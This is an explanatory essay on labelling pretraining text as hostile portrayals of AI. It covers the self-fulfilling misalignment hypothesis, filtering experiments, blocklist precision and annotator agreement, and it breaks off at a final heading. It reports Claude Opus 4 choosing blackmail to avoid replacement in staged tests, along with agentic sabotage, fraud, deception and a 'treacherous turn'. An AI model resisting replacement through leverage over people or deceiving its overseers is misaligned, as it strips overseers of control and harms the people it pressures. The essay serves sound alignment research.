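# Labelling text as a hostile portrayal of AI: definitions, annotator agreement and achievable precision

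## Why anyone would label text for how it portrays AI

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Developers call this stage pretraining and the text the pretraining corpus. The result is a base model, which can continue any document but has no settled character. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend. Misaligned behaviour includes deceiving users, hoarding resources and resisting shutdown.

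The text used to train language models includes a lot of writing about AI, such as novels with murderous computers, news stories about chatbots gone wrong, and research papers on how a future system might deceive its developers. Some researchers suspect that a model trained on descriptions of badly behaved AI becomes more likely to behave that way, a hypothesis known as self-fulfilling misalignment. If they are right, developers may want to find such documents and delete them, tag them, or outweigh them with documents that portray AI more favourably. To find them, developers need a label such as *hostile AI portrayal*, defined here as text that presents an AI system as acting or intending to act against people. A thriller, a review of the thriller, a news report and a joke can all contain the same sentence about a machine that wants to kill people, so whoever applies the label has to decide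 which of them count.

### The hypothesis

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, wrote in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that training a powerful model to predict a blog post arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. The proposed mechanism is a kind of role-play. A base model continues a prompt in the way its training text makes likely, so it may continue a prompt about an AI facing shutdown the way such stories usually go.

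There is some evidence that models can come to behave in ways their training text describes. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements including that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company named Latent makes Pangolin. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. A less clear case comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. During training, a Claude 4 model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research, probably because transcripts of that research were in its training data. Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

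The replies to Turner's post contain the main objections. Bronson Schoen looked at an analysis that traced a model's stated wish to stay switched on back to the training texts that most influenced it. The most influential was a script featuring HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the second was a passage about a man dying of thirst who watches a snake approach. Schoen concluded that a model can learn self-preservation without any stories about AI, so removing those stories would make little difference. Another commenter, Raemon, expected a sufficiently capable system to rediscover deception on its own, and wanted AI systems to know about these failures so that they can help prevent them. Turner answered that he worried training on "AI deceives" strengthens the tendency to deceive, and that he had never aimed to keep models ignorant of deception.

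The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also raised the political worry that people would use the hypothesis to blame those who warn about AI for the danger they describe. In a disclaimer added to the essay, Turner wrote that interventions should target AI training and that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions.

### What happened when researchers changed the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards) from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Only the text about AI differed. One model got ordinary web data. A second got data from which the team had removed nearly all discussion of AI, using a word list. Two more got the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations.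 The AI systems took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in each. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads beyond what the documents described. The last column below shows results on the 2,671 scenarios after all the models had received the same post-training, with a prompt telling the model that it is helpful, honest and harmless.

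| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | Matched questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The 14-point drop in the second row is weaker evidence for a label than it looks, because the filter removed neutral and technical writing about AI along with the hostile kind. The drop therefore doesn't show how much the hostile writing contributed. The third row is a more direct test of hostile portrayal. It shows an effect of 6 points on matched questions and none on held-out ones, and after post-training the model in that row did better than the one trained on ordinary data.

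But hostile text can change a model's behaviour quite a lot if it comes late in training. When Tice and colleagues added the misaligned documents only in about the last tenth of base training, misaligned choices rose to 67%, and when they added them only in the final 1%, to 74%. Those increases did carry over to the held-out questions, and part of them remained after post-training. The team has no firm explanation, but they suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to correct.

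They are lukewarm about filtering. When the training data already included aligned documents, removing AI text lowered misaligned choices further, from 9% to 4% on matched questions, but the gap mostly closed after post-training. They do not think that gain justifies the complexity of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful data, except for especially harmful material and text such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Their aligned documents also often show an AI considering a harmful act and then deciding against it. A crude detector of hostile portrayals would probably flag many of these documents and so remove the text that worked best.

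The study's limits apply to all of these numbers. Each condition had a single training run, the questions offered only two answers, and the synthetic documents resembled the test scenarios.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tested how widely the result holds. They trained a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on 230,000 of the same synthetic documents between pretraining and post-training. One copy got aligned documents, another got misaligned ones, and a third skipped this step. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training that could have confounded the comparison.

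On the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, the three models came out in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. That order did not hold on tests less similar to the training documents. On most tests of ordinary chat, the aligned and misaligned models scored about the same, and both matched or beat the model trained on neither set. On tests where the models acted as agents and used tools to carry out tasks, average scores did not differ significantly. The OpenAI team suggests that training on accounts of alignment failures of any kind may make the topic more salient to a model, however the stories end. They also concede that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that they tried only one kind of document. The result still complicates the case for deleting hostile portrayals, because training on them did no visible harm on the more realistic tests.

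### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail tests

The most public claim about hostile text concerns Claude. In 2025 Anthropic's testers gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional scenario in which another system was about to replace it, and let Opus 4 discover that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) explained that they built the scenario so that the model's only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that models sometimes chose blackmail, and that Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases.

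In May 2026, Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Alexandra Leistner reported the statement for Euronews in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*. The research behind the statement supports a broader claim.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a technical account. Nearly all of Claude's safety training was chat without tool use. On this account, Claude fell back in an unfamiliar setting on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI, and it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. Two findings support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had stepped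 out of its trained character. Further training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Both findings are consistent with the belief about evil-AI text, but neither isolates the effect of that text. Good stories might improve a model whatever had made it worse. Kutasov and colleagues added text and changed names, but did not remove hostile text and retrain. Pretraining data also includes many thrillers in which people blackmail each other, so a model could have learned blackmail from those.

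Anthropic found that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test, but the test covers only one scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

None of these teams removed only the hostile portrayals and kept the rest of the writing about AI. That experiment would come closest to settling whether hostile portrayals matter in a real corpus, and it requires a usable label. The label is therefore useful even to a researcher who doubts that deleting such text will ever be worthwhile.

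### From a guideline to a classifier

The first step in making a label is to write an annotation guideline, which sets out when the label applies, ideally with examples of hard cases. Two or more annotators then label the same sample of documents independently. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often they give the same answer, and a low figure usually means that the guideline or the category itself is vague. Where annotators differ, a majority vote or an expert decides. The result is called the gold label, and everyone who later uses the data treats it as correct, although it is sometimes wrong.

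Next, engineers train a classifier on part of the gold-labelled sample. This is a program, often a small language model, that scores each new document, say from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to deserve the label. Someone picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every document that scores above it. The engineers then test the classifier on the rest of the sample, which it has not seen.

Suppose that held-back sample has 100 documents, and annotators judged 10 of them to be hostile AI portrayals.

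| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile portrayal | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Anything else | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of all documents that deserve the label: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- **Recall** is the share of deserving documents that the classifier flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of undeserving documents that it flags all the same: 9 of 90, or 10%.
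- **Precision** is the share of flagged documents that deserve the flag: 8 of 17, or 47%.

People often confuse the last two. This classifier wrongly flags only one in ten non-hostile documents, yet more than half of the documents it flags are non-hostile, because non-hostile documents are much more common. If hostile portrayals were rarer, the same classifier would have even lower precision. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more hostile documents. A stricter setting might flag 5 hostile documents and 1 other, raising precision to 83% but lowering recall to 50%.

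### Which errors each use can bear

Deletion is the most demanding use. Transformer estimates that it needs roughly 90% recall, since a model can still learn from whatever the classifier misses, and the classifier in the table falls short of that. Every false positive also removes a document that should have been kept. Tice and colleagues accepted this for their experiment. They prioritised recall, and their word list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The filtered model lost only about a point on average across seven capability benchmarks, so indiscriminate deletion did little general damage at that scale. But benchmarks of arithmetic and common sense would hardly detect the loss of careful writing about how AI systems fail, which is the knowledge Raemon wanted models to keep. Tice and colleagues think their filter is probably unsuitable for production training.

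Labelling errors do less harm when developers tag documents instead of removing them. In conditional pretraining, developers keep the documents in the corpus and mark them, for instance as "good" or "bad" stories about AI, so that the model can learn from the bad ones without imitating them. Missed documents matter less because the model may generalise from tagged examples to similar untagged ones, and a wrong tag removes no text. The danger is systematic error. If the classifier tags most news reports about AI accidents as "bad", the model may learn to group accurate reporting with fiction about killer robots.

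Developers need the label least when they try to outweigh hostile text. They can add documents about well-behaved AI to an unfiltered corpus, as Tice and colleagues did, without deciding which existing documents are hostile.

Measuring, meaning an estimate of how much of a corpus portrays AI as hostile, can live with many individual mistakes provided that their rates are known. In the table the classifier flags 17% of documents when the true figure is 10%. The correction is simple:

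prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

With the numbers above, the formula gives back (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10. It assumes that the classifier errs at the same rates in the corpus as in the test sample. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of forum posts but 30% of film reviews, error rates measured on a sample of mostly forum posts will produce a badly wrong estimate for a corpus of mostly reviews.

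## What the label could mean

All of those calculations assume that someone can say which documents should get the label. But the phrase *hostile AI portrayal* is ambiguous, because it could mean either a portrayal of a hostile AI or a portrayal that is hostile to AI. Many texts contain both, which makes the difference easy to miss.

| | Text hostile to AI | Text neutral or friendly to AI |
|---|---|---|
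| AI acts against people | An essay warning that future systems will overpower their makers, and calling for a ban | A fond review of a film with a murderous computer |
| AI does nothing against people | An attack on a harmless but useless chatbot | Instructions for setting up a dictation program |

A program that scores sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, would flag the attack on the chatbot and pass the film review. For anyone worried about self-fulfilling misalignment, this is backwards, because the film's computer behaves far worse than the chatbot. The table's columns matter for studying public opinion, while its rows matter for choosing training data.

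Many real texts fit the lower left cell. The Next Web's *The 6 unholy AI systems thou shalt not develop* (2020) is a column attacking six uses of AI, including predicting who will commit crimes and ranking job applicants. Its author calls AI "dangerous snake oil" when people apply it badly. But the column does not describe any of these systems as wanting anything. Its author objects that the software cannot do what its makers promise and that using it harms people.

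The label should depend on what the AI does in the text. Annotators still have to decide what counts as an AI, what counts as acting against people, and how much of a document has to be about an AI doing so.

### What counts as AI

The linguist Bender (2026) argues that the term artificial intelligence "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies" and never has. The 1950s research proposal that introduced the term covered programming languages and computational complexity as well as artificial neurons. Fiction adds another problem because a novel may never call its ship's computer an AI.

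Robots are the easiest of the doubtful cases to classify. An android that chooses its own targets is an AI, whatever the author calls it, and a bomb-disposal robot that a soldier steers remotely is a tool. Algorithms are harder. A program that ranks job applicants makes decisions of a sort, and journalists routinely call it AI, but it is clearly not a character.

Hostility to AI is hard to separate from hostility to the companies that make it, because people talk about a product and its maker together. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from the public, and in 57 of them, about 0.5%, AI was a thief. One respondent explained that AI uses other people's writing and drawings and was "created to steal jobs". In the metaphor the AI is the thief, but the word "created" implies that the purpose came from whoever built it. An annotator who takes the metaphor literally would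 label it a hostile portrayal of AI, while one who reads it as a complaint about technology companies would not.

The label could also cover aliens, ghosts and other minds that are neither human nor artificial. One reason to include them is that a model might conceivably learn from stories about alien invasions how non-human intelligences treat people. But the label would then apply to a large part of science fiction in which no AI appears.

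A workable rule is to count as AI any artificial system that makes its own decisions in the text, whatever it is called. This includes androids and ship's computers but excludes remote-controlled machines, companies and aliens. Hiring software would also count, but it would seldom meet the test for hostility.

### What counts as hostile

The strictest test is intent. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches online posts for real cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its users or developers do not share. Its more than 1,000 keywords include words as ordinary as "control" and "feedback", so the scoring rubric does most of the filtering. The rubric gives clear jokes a score of 0 and treats doubtful cases as mundane errors. This excludes the many posts in which a chatbot simply got something wrong, but the number of incidents depends partly on this default and would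 be much higher if doubtful cases counted as scheming.

People also disagree about when a text portrays a machine as having a mind. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two annotators looked for sentences that present AI as having emotions or taking emotionally charged actions. In coverage published after ChatGPT's release, one counted 21 such sentences and the other counted 2.

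Much writing about dangerous AI describes systems that bear no ill will. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) points out that even a benign, properly designed system may be a serious risk because it is more intelligent than people and acts faster than they can respond. If a driverless car in a news story fails to see a pedestrian, that is an accident. If a machine in a novel diverts a city's water to cool its processors, knowing that people will go thirsty, it has chosen its goal over their lives, even though it hates no one. A guideline can separate these cases by counting a system only if, as the text describes it, it knows about the harm and goes ahead, which would include the novel's machine but not the car.

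Misuse raises a different problem because the hostile party is a person. When a fraudster clones a voice to rob a pensioner, the AI itself isn't hostile. Weapons are harder to classify. The same taxonomy describes distinguishing a "malevolent AI" from a merely more effective weapon as an important problem for AI safety research, and it ranks AI that someone deliberately makes malevolent as the most dangerous kind. In a story about such a machine, both the builder and the machine are hostile. The two annotators in the media study had a separate code for military AI "with unclear positioning", which they used 14 and 12 times for coverage before ChatGPT. These close totals don't show that the annotators picked the same sentences.

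Careful annotators are most likely to disagree about an AI that disobeys for good ends. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) argues that the usual signs of a strategic, goal-directed AI do not separate hostile systems from virtuous ones. An AI that deceives its operators to stop a massacre plans and conceals just as a hostile one would. The same difficulty arose in the test questions that Tice and colleagues wrote for their training experiments. In one question, an AI has information that another AI needs to solve a safety-critical problem, but it can share the information only through an unauthorised channel. The answer key marks sharing as aligned and staying within the rules as misaligned. GPT-5.2, prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, chose to stay within the rules, and Tice and colleagues concede that this choice was arguably just as good.

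Such questions were rare in their set, where GPT-5.2 gave the "misaligned" answer less than 1% of the time. But the team designed the questions to have an obvious answer, while novelists write situations that don't have one. If the label is to mean acting against people, it should require that the system harm people or take away their control over their own affairs, and disobeying an order shouldn't be enough. Under that definition, a machine that seizes power over humanity for humanity's own good would count.

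### How much of the text, and which piece of it

A document may be about HAL 9000, include it in one scene, or mention it as a passing comparison in an article about thermostats. The label therefore needs a rule for how central the hostile AI must be. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about teenagers and AI, uses a classifier that gives each post one primary theme and up to two secondary ones. It adds a secondary theme only when the post gives substantial support for a distinct meaning. A guideline for hostile portrayal could similarly count a document only if the hostile AI is a primary or secondary theme, which would exclude the thermostat article.

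The unit of annotation matters just as much. The media study coded sentences, and the Reddit study coded posts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used a classifier to score about 500 million whole documents from 0 to 5 for harm of any kind, whether or not it involved AI, and treated a score of 3 or more as harmful. The corpus had about 500 billion tokens, so documents averaged roughly 1,000 tokens, but web documents range from one line to a whole book.

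That variation creates a bias if one bad passage is enough to flag a document. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and its mistakes are independent, a harmless document with *n* passages has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of being wrongly flagged. That chance is 1% for one passage and about 39% for 50. Long reports and books would be removed much more often than short posts, even if they were no more hostile.

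Small units have the opposite weakness, because a short passage may not contain enough context to judge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an unfriendly AI behaves well at first so that people will let it out of confinement. In a novel built on that idea, the early chapters alone would show a well-behaved AI. An annotator who read only a sentence in which the AI saves a child would label it "not hostile", which would be wrong, or at least inconsistent with the last chapter.

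The Reddit study again has a sensible compromise. Its classifier labels the whole post but must quote a short piece of it as evidence, and it can answer that there is insufficient context. When developers mean to delete or tag whole training documents, the document is the natural unit to label, and the quotation would let a second annotator see what the first relied on. Developers can also intervene inside a document, as Minder and colleagues do by inserting short moral comments at a random point in a text. The model that writes each comment is given only the text before that point. For that kind of intervention, a label for the passage would be more useful than one for the entire document.

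### The blocklist behind the filtering experiment

Tice and colleagues had to settle all of these questions to filter their training data. They did so with a blocklist of 685 terms in nine categories, which flags any document containing a listed word or combination of words.

| Category | Terms | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional hostile AI | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Flags at once |
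| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Flags at once |
| AI laboratories | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Flags at once |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Flags at once |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | ai, robot, autonomous system | Flags with any term from the four rows below |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | Needs an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | Needs an entity |
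| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Needs an entity |
| Extinction-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | Needs an entity |

The program searches the full text of a document, so an entity and a negative word can be thousands of words apart and unrelated. The 128 entity terms and 336 negative terms make 43,008 possible pairs, some of which are very poor evidence of hostility. "Goals" is presumably on the list because writers on AI risk discuss the goals of AI systems, but a cheerful report on a robot football match also gets flagged if it mentions the goals scored. "Transformer" is ambiguous even on its own, because it can mean either the design behind current language models or a piece of electrical equipment.

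The list flagged most documents because they contained both an entity and a negative word. The next most common reason was general AI vocabulary. One of the most frequent triggers was the pair "agents" and "risk", which could easily appear on a page about infectious agents or insurance agents. That may help explain why biology and ecology are among the main topics of the flagged text, along with science, software, and military and government matters.

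To develop the list, the team labelled 529 documents by hand. Some had nothing to do with AI, some discussed it neutrally, and a few showed AI behaving well. The remaining 230 counted as misalignment discourse, which the team defined broadly enough to include any intelligent non-human entity in conflict with humans, such as invading aliens. The team then aimed for a list that would catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The finished list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training.

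The 100% recall in that target applies to the examples the team used to tune the list, so it isn't an estimate of recall on new documents. If the finished list had caught all of 230 new, randomly chosen examples, the team could have said with 95% confidence that its recall was above about 98.7%. They can't infer this from examples that helped them choose the terms. The way the team found the documents weakens the figure further, because most came from web pages containing science-fiction terms, the forum LessWrong, and a collection of AI safety literature. A story that calls its hostile machine only "the caretaker" and uses none of the usual vocabulary would probably never have entered the sample.

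Tice and colleagues report no precision figure in either the main text or the appendix on filtering, and they give no measure of agreement between annotators.

The public dataset *Self-Fulfilling Model Organisms* appears to be a version of the labelled set, since it draws on the same sources. One entry, a design studio's page about data centres for the software company Oracle, mentions HAL 9000 near the top. The annotators marked the page as unrelated and not something to filter, but the blocklist would mistakenly flag it because it contains that name.

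*The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, is also marked as unrelated, although it discusses AI as one of the gravest dangers facing humanity. The longest text in the dataset has about 45,000 characters, so the entry can hold only a small part of the book. The label may well be right for that part, but a developer would be wrong to apply it to the whole book.

The dataset also has separate fields for how a document bears on alignment and whether the filter should catch it. This is useful because an introduction to neural networks is a correct hit for a filter meant to remove text about AI, but a false positive for a hostility label.

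### Three definitions and three filtered documents

The possible rulings add up to at least three quite different labels:

- **Broad:** the text presents AI as a source of harm or danger, whatever the cause.
- **Intent-based:** the text presents an AI system that knowingly acts, or plans to act, against people.
- **Model-relevant:** the text would teach a language model that an AI like itself acts against people.

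Transformer describes the worry in nearly the broadest terms, as covering "pretty much anything that describes how AI might misbehave". The intent-based definition follows the rulings suggested above. The model-relevant definition is a more literal reading of the hypothesis, and applying it requires some theory of what a model learns from.

Minder and colleagues define a persona as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across documents from one speaker. One hypothesis is that a model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and that post-training then assembles the assistant from fragments of them. On this view, text is relevant if it supplies a fragment that ends up in the assistant.

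It is not obvious which text about hostile AI affects a model's behaviour. A persona belongs to a speaker, so HAL's dialogue might matter a great deal, while an essay about deceptive AI would mainly teach the model to sound like a worried essayist. But models can also take on behaviour from plain statements about them, which is how one chatbot learned to answer in German. If descriptions affect behaviour as much as dialogue does, the essay is relevant too.

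It also matters which AI the model takes itself to be. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that actual examples of chatbots in training text overwhelmingly show them behaving well, while experts focus on how easily users can break their safeguards, and discussions of future superintelligence focus on misalignment. The paper also argues that if AI develops gradually, a new model should base its expectations mostly on the systems just before it, so the killer computers of 1960s stories would count for little. But it cites an Anthropic study in which asking a model about itself strongly activated an internal feature for AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control, which is some evidence that the old stories still matter.

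Tice and colleagues print three examples of documents that their blocklist flagged. GPT-5.1, a language model, also marked these for removal in a separate analysis, so we can't attribute the flags to the word list alone.

| Filtered document | Broad | Intent-based | Model-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a hearing on military AI ethics | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Podcast remark about genocidal conflict | Only if other species count as AI | No | Probably not |
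| Column on AI uses to avoid | Yes | No | Probably not |

The hearing, held at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2019, was one of three for which the Defense Innovation Board sought public comment while preparing principles for the ethical use of AI by the US Department of Defense (Maderer, 2019, *The Balance of AI, Ethics and the Military*). The filtered report mentions a robot that looks for land mines, and the public's suggestions included using AI to help minimise civilian casualties. The subject is dangerous enough to meet the broad definition because it involves weapons, but no machine in the report attacks anyone, and a chatbot would probably learn little from it about how to behave.

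The podcast excerpt is mostly an advertisement for a course on networking, followed by one remark about permanent "genocidal conflict" between humans and another intelligent species. Tice and colleagues' caption describes this as a conflict between humans and AIs, but the full transcript from The Jordan Harbinger Show shows that the host and guest weren't talking about AI. The guest, the futurist Byron Reese, had suggested that planets with several intelligent species die out. Harbinger, the host, agreed that humans would fight any human-like species as clever as themselves, and Reese replied that there used to be other human species.

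The passage contains no AI, and the episode as a whole is rather favourable to it. Elsewhere in the episode, Reese compares AI to giving people "a bigger brain" and insists that whatever raises human productivity is good for humans. The excerpt might still be a correct hit under the team's category, because another species is an intelligent non-human entity. The team's caption suggests that someone who had defined the category that broadly then mistook another species for a hostile AI.

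The column is the Next Web piece on predictive policing and hiring software. It contains both "AI" and "dangerous", which is enough for the blocklist to match it. Its author explicitly leaves out autonomous weapons and deepfakes, so the column lacks even the topics closest to a hostile machine.

Three examples are too few to estimate a rate, and the team may have chosen them to show variety. But none of the three meets the intent-based definition, and the broad definition is the only one that two of them clearly meet. A precision figure for this blocklist would therefore mean very little unless the definition was stated.

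### What would make a definition valid

Agreement between annotators shows that a label is reliable, but a label used to choose training data also has to be valid, meaning that it identifies the text that changes how a model behaves. Annotators could agree perfectly on whether a document contains the word "robot", for example, even if that label has no bearing on how models behave.

An experiment could test this directly. Researchers would remove everything that fits one definition and train a model on the rest. They would train a second model after instead removing the same amount of other writing about AI, matched for length and source. If the first model made clearly fewer misaligned choices, text that fits the definition would be more harmful to train on than other writing about AI. The same method could compare definitions. If removing the documents that only the broad definition covers,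 such as the column on hiring software, made no difference, they could stay in the corpus.

Three definitions, a control for each and one unfiltered model would require seven training runs. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000, so the set would cost about $245,000, or $735,000 with three runs of each to allow for chance. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford this. The more likely difficulty is that the effect would be too small to detect. A narrow definition may cover so little text that removing it changes a small model less than chance variation between identical training runs does. Researchers could get a stronger signal by adding text of each kind late in training, when it has the largest effect, but this wouldn't show how the text affects a model at its natural frequency.

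All three definitions would be weakened if a model made misaligned choices just as often after hostile portrayals of AI were removed from its training data, because stories about desperate people (such as the man dying of thirst) had taught it the same behaviour. No rewording of the guideline would then make the label useful for deciding what to delete. The label could still be useful for measuring how writers portray AI, which only requires it to match what readers find in the text.

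Until someone runs such a test, the intent-based definition is the best default. It fits the hypothesis better than the broad definition does, and annotators can apply it by reading the document. The model-relevant definition is closer to what developers want to know, but to apply it annotators would have to predict the result of a training run, which even researchers who do the training often get wrong.

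## Fiction and reporting

The intent-based definition covers both a novel in which a computer murders its crew and a news report about a real system that knowingly harmed someone. A developer might want to remove one and keep the other, so annotators also need to record whether each text is fiction or reporting.

A fiction writer invites readers to imagine events without asserting that they happened, while a reporter asserts that they did. This distinction has little to do with whether the text is true. A novel that gets every street in London right is still fiction. A newspaper story that turns out to be false is still reporting, and so is a hoax, because the hoaxer wants people to believe it.

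### Why the wording doesn't settle it

The sentence "The system ignored the shutdown command and locked its operators out" could come from a thriller or a newspaper. Novelists borrow the form of diaries, letters and official reports, and journalists often report real events as stories, with scenes, dialogue and suspense.

The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues used in their training experiments are an extreme case. Language models made up all the events, but only some of the documents look like fiction. They include science fiction passages and film plot summaries, as well as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters. OpenAI printed two examples when it reused the documents. One is a film outline called "The Watcher Within", in which an AI named Astra checks another AI's code and chooses to be honest. The other is presented as a news feature about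 a "controlled study" in which an AI monitor notices a flaw in another AI's code and keeps quiet. The plots are similar, but the AIs make opposite choices. Although the study never took place, a reader would still take the first document for fiction and the second for reporting, mostly because of the headings.

Someone who knew where the news feature came from would call it invented, but that information isn't available to an annotator who has only the text, or to a language model in training. A guideline should therefore classify a text as fiction or reporting by how it presents its events. Under that rule, the feature is false reporting.

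### Six hard cases

It helps to ask annotators both what kind of document they are reading and how it presents the AI's hostile act, because the answers often differ.

| Text | Kind of document | The AI's hostile act |
|---|---|---|
| Plot summary of *2001* | Reference | Invented |
| Film review that retells the plot | Review | Invented |
| Fan encyclopedia entry on HAL 9000 | Reference | Invented, though the text may not admit it |
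| *AI 2027* | Forecast told as a story | Possible |
| The invented news feature | News | Presented as real |
| True report of the Claude blackmail test | News | Real, but inside a staged test |

The claims in a plot summary are about a story, so "HAL kills most of the crew" is true only of the film. A single fiction-or-not label on the document would get this wrong, because the summary is nonfiction but the killing it describes is fictional.

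Fan encyclopedia entries are harder to recognise as fiction, because fans often write as if the fictional world were real. An entry might state that HAL became operational in Urbana, Illinois, and then list its victims in the tone of a biography, with the film's title given only in a box at the side of the page. If a program that extracts the main text drops the box, the remaining text reads like an account of a real computer.

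*AI 2027* is a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published as a narrative. Tice and colleagues reprint a passage from it that begins "Agent-4 proceeds as before, but more cautiously this time". Kokotajlo and his co-writers don't assert that Agent-4 exists, only that something like it could. The text is therefore a claim about risk as well as a story, and neither "real" nor "invented" describes it accurately.

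Tice and colleagues gave that passage to Claude Opus 4.5, which turned it into a test question about an AI designing its own successor. They then had other models write thousands of documents about the scenarios in such questions, some written as news. A scene from a forecast could therefore reappear as a report of something that had already happened.

In the blackmail test, a real model wrote a threat to a fictional engineer. A careful news report makes clear that the engineer was fictional, but a headline may state only that an AI blackmailed an engineer. An annotator who sees just that headline and the first paragraph would reasonably record a real crime.

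### How well people recognise fiction on the web

Linguists use "register" to mean a kind of text, such as a news report, short story, review or forum discussion. Egbert, Biber and Davies had ordinary web users label 53,000 English pages by register to create the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), as they describe in *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification*.

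The team first asked people to pick a register from a list, but agreement was too low for the labels to be usable. After ten pilot studies they had replaced the list with a series of easier questions: whether the text began as speech or writing, whether it had one author or several people talking, and whether its main purpose was to narrate, inform, give an opinion or something else. The answers led to one of eight broad registers, and the rater then chose among narrower ones. The team paid 908 people 11 cents a page, and four of them labelled each page independently.

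At least three of the four annotators agreed on the broad register for 69% of the 48,147 usable pages. The team also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what guessing would give. Kappa was a middling 0.47 for the broad registers and 0.40 for the narrower ones, although the task sounds easy.

They are also not figures for telling fiction from reporting. The team's original scheme had one category for nonfiction narrative and another for "fiction/personal narrative", which put novels together with diaries. During the pilots they merged the two into a single Narrative register. Two raters who both chose Narrative therefore count as agreeing even if one thought the page was a short story and the other thought it was news. Only the narrower labels separate them:

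| Narrower register | Pages where at least three raters agreed | Pages where all four agreed | Unanimous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | 527 | 457 | 87% |
| News report or blog | 7,967 | 4,467 | 56% |
| Review | 1,145 | 554 | 48% |
| Short story | 117 | 40 | 34% |
| Personal or diary blog | 1,718 | 545 | 32% |
| Novel | 32 | 7 | 22% |

Even when three raters were sure that a page was a short story, the fourth usually chose another label. Some of these disagreements are harmless, since a rater who chose "novel" would still have recognised the page as fiction. Others may matter, because a first-person short story can look a lot like a diary, and agreement was similarly low for personal blogs.

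The table also shows that fiction is rare. Short stories and novels together come to 149 pages, and news reports outnumber them by 53 to 1. If a classifier mistook 1% of those news reports for fiction, it would add about 80 mislabelled reports to the 149 pages of actual fiction.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) give a more recent estimate in *Organize the Web*, based on the amount of text instead of the number of pages. They used a tool called WebOrganizer to sort a 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 formats. Creative writing, which includes poems and song lyrics as well as stories, made up 1.9% of the text, and news articles made up 9.0%.

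Those shares can change a lot when developers select text for quality. Wettig and colleagues found that one widely used filter, DCLM-fasttext, raised the share of creative writing to 5.4% and cut the share of news to 3.9%. Tice and colleagues trained their models mainly on DCLM, the dataset associated with that filter, so their training data may have contained more creative writing than news. To estimate how many of the hostile portrayals of AI in a corpus are fictional, researchers would have to use the corpus after filtering.

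### What classifiers can do

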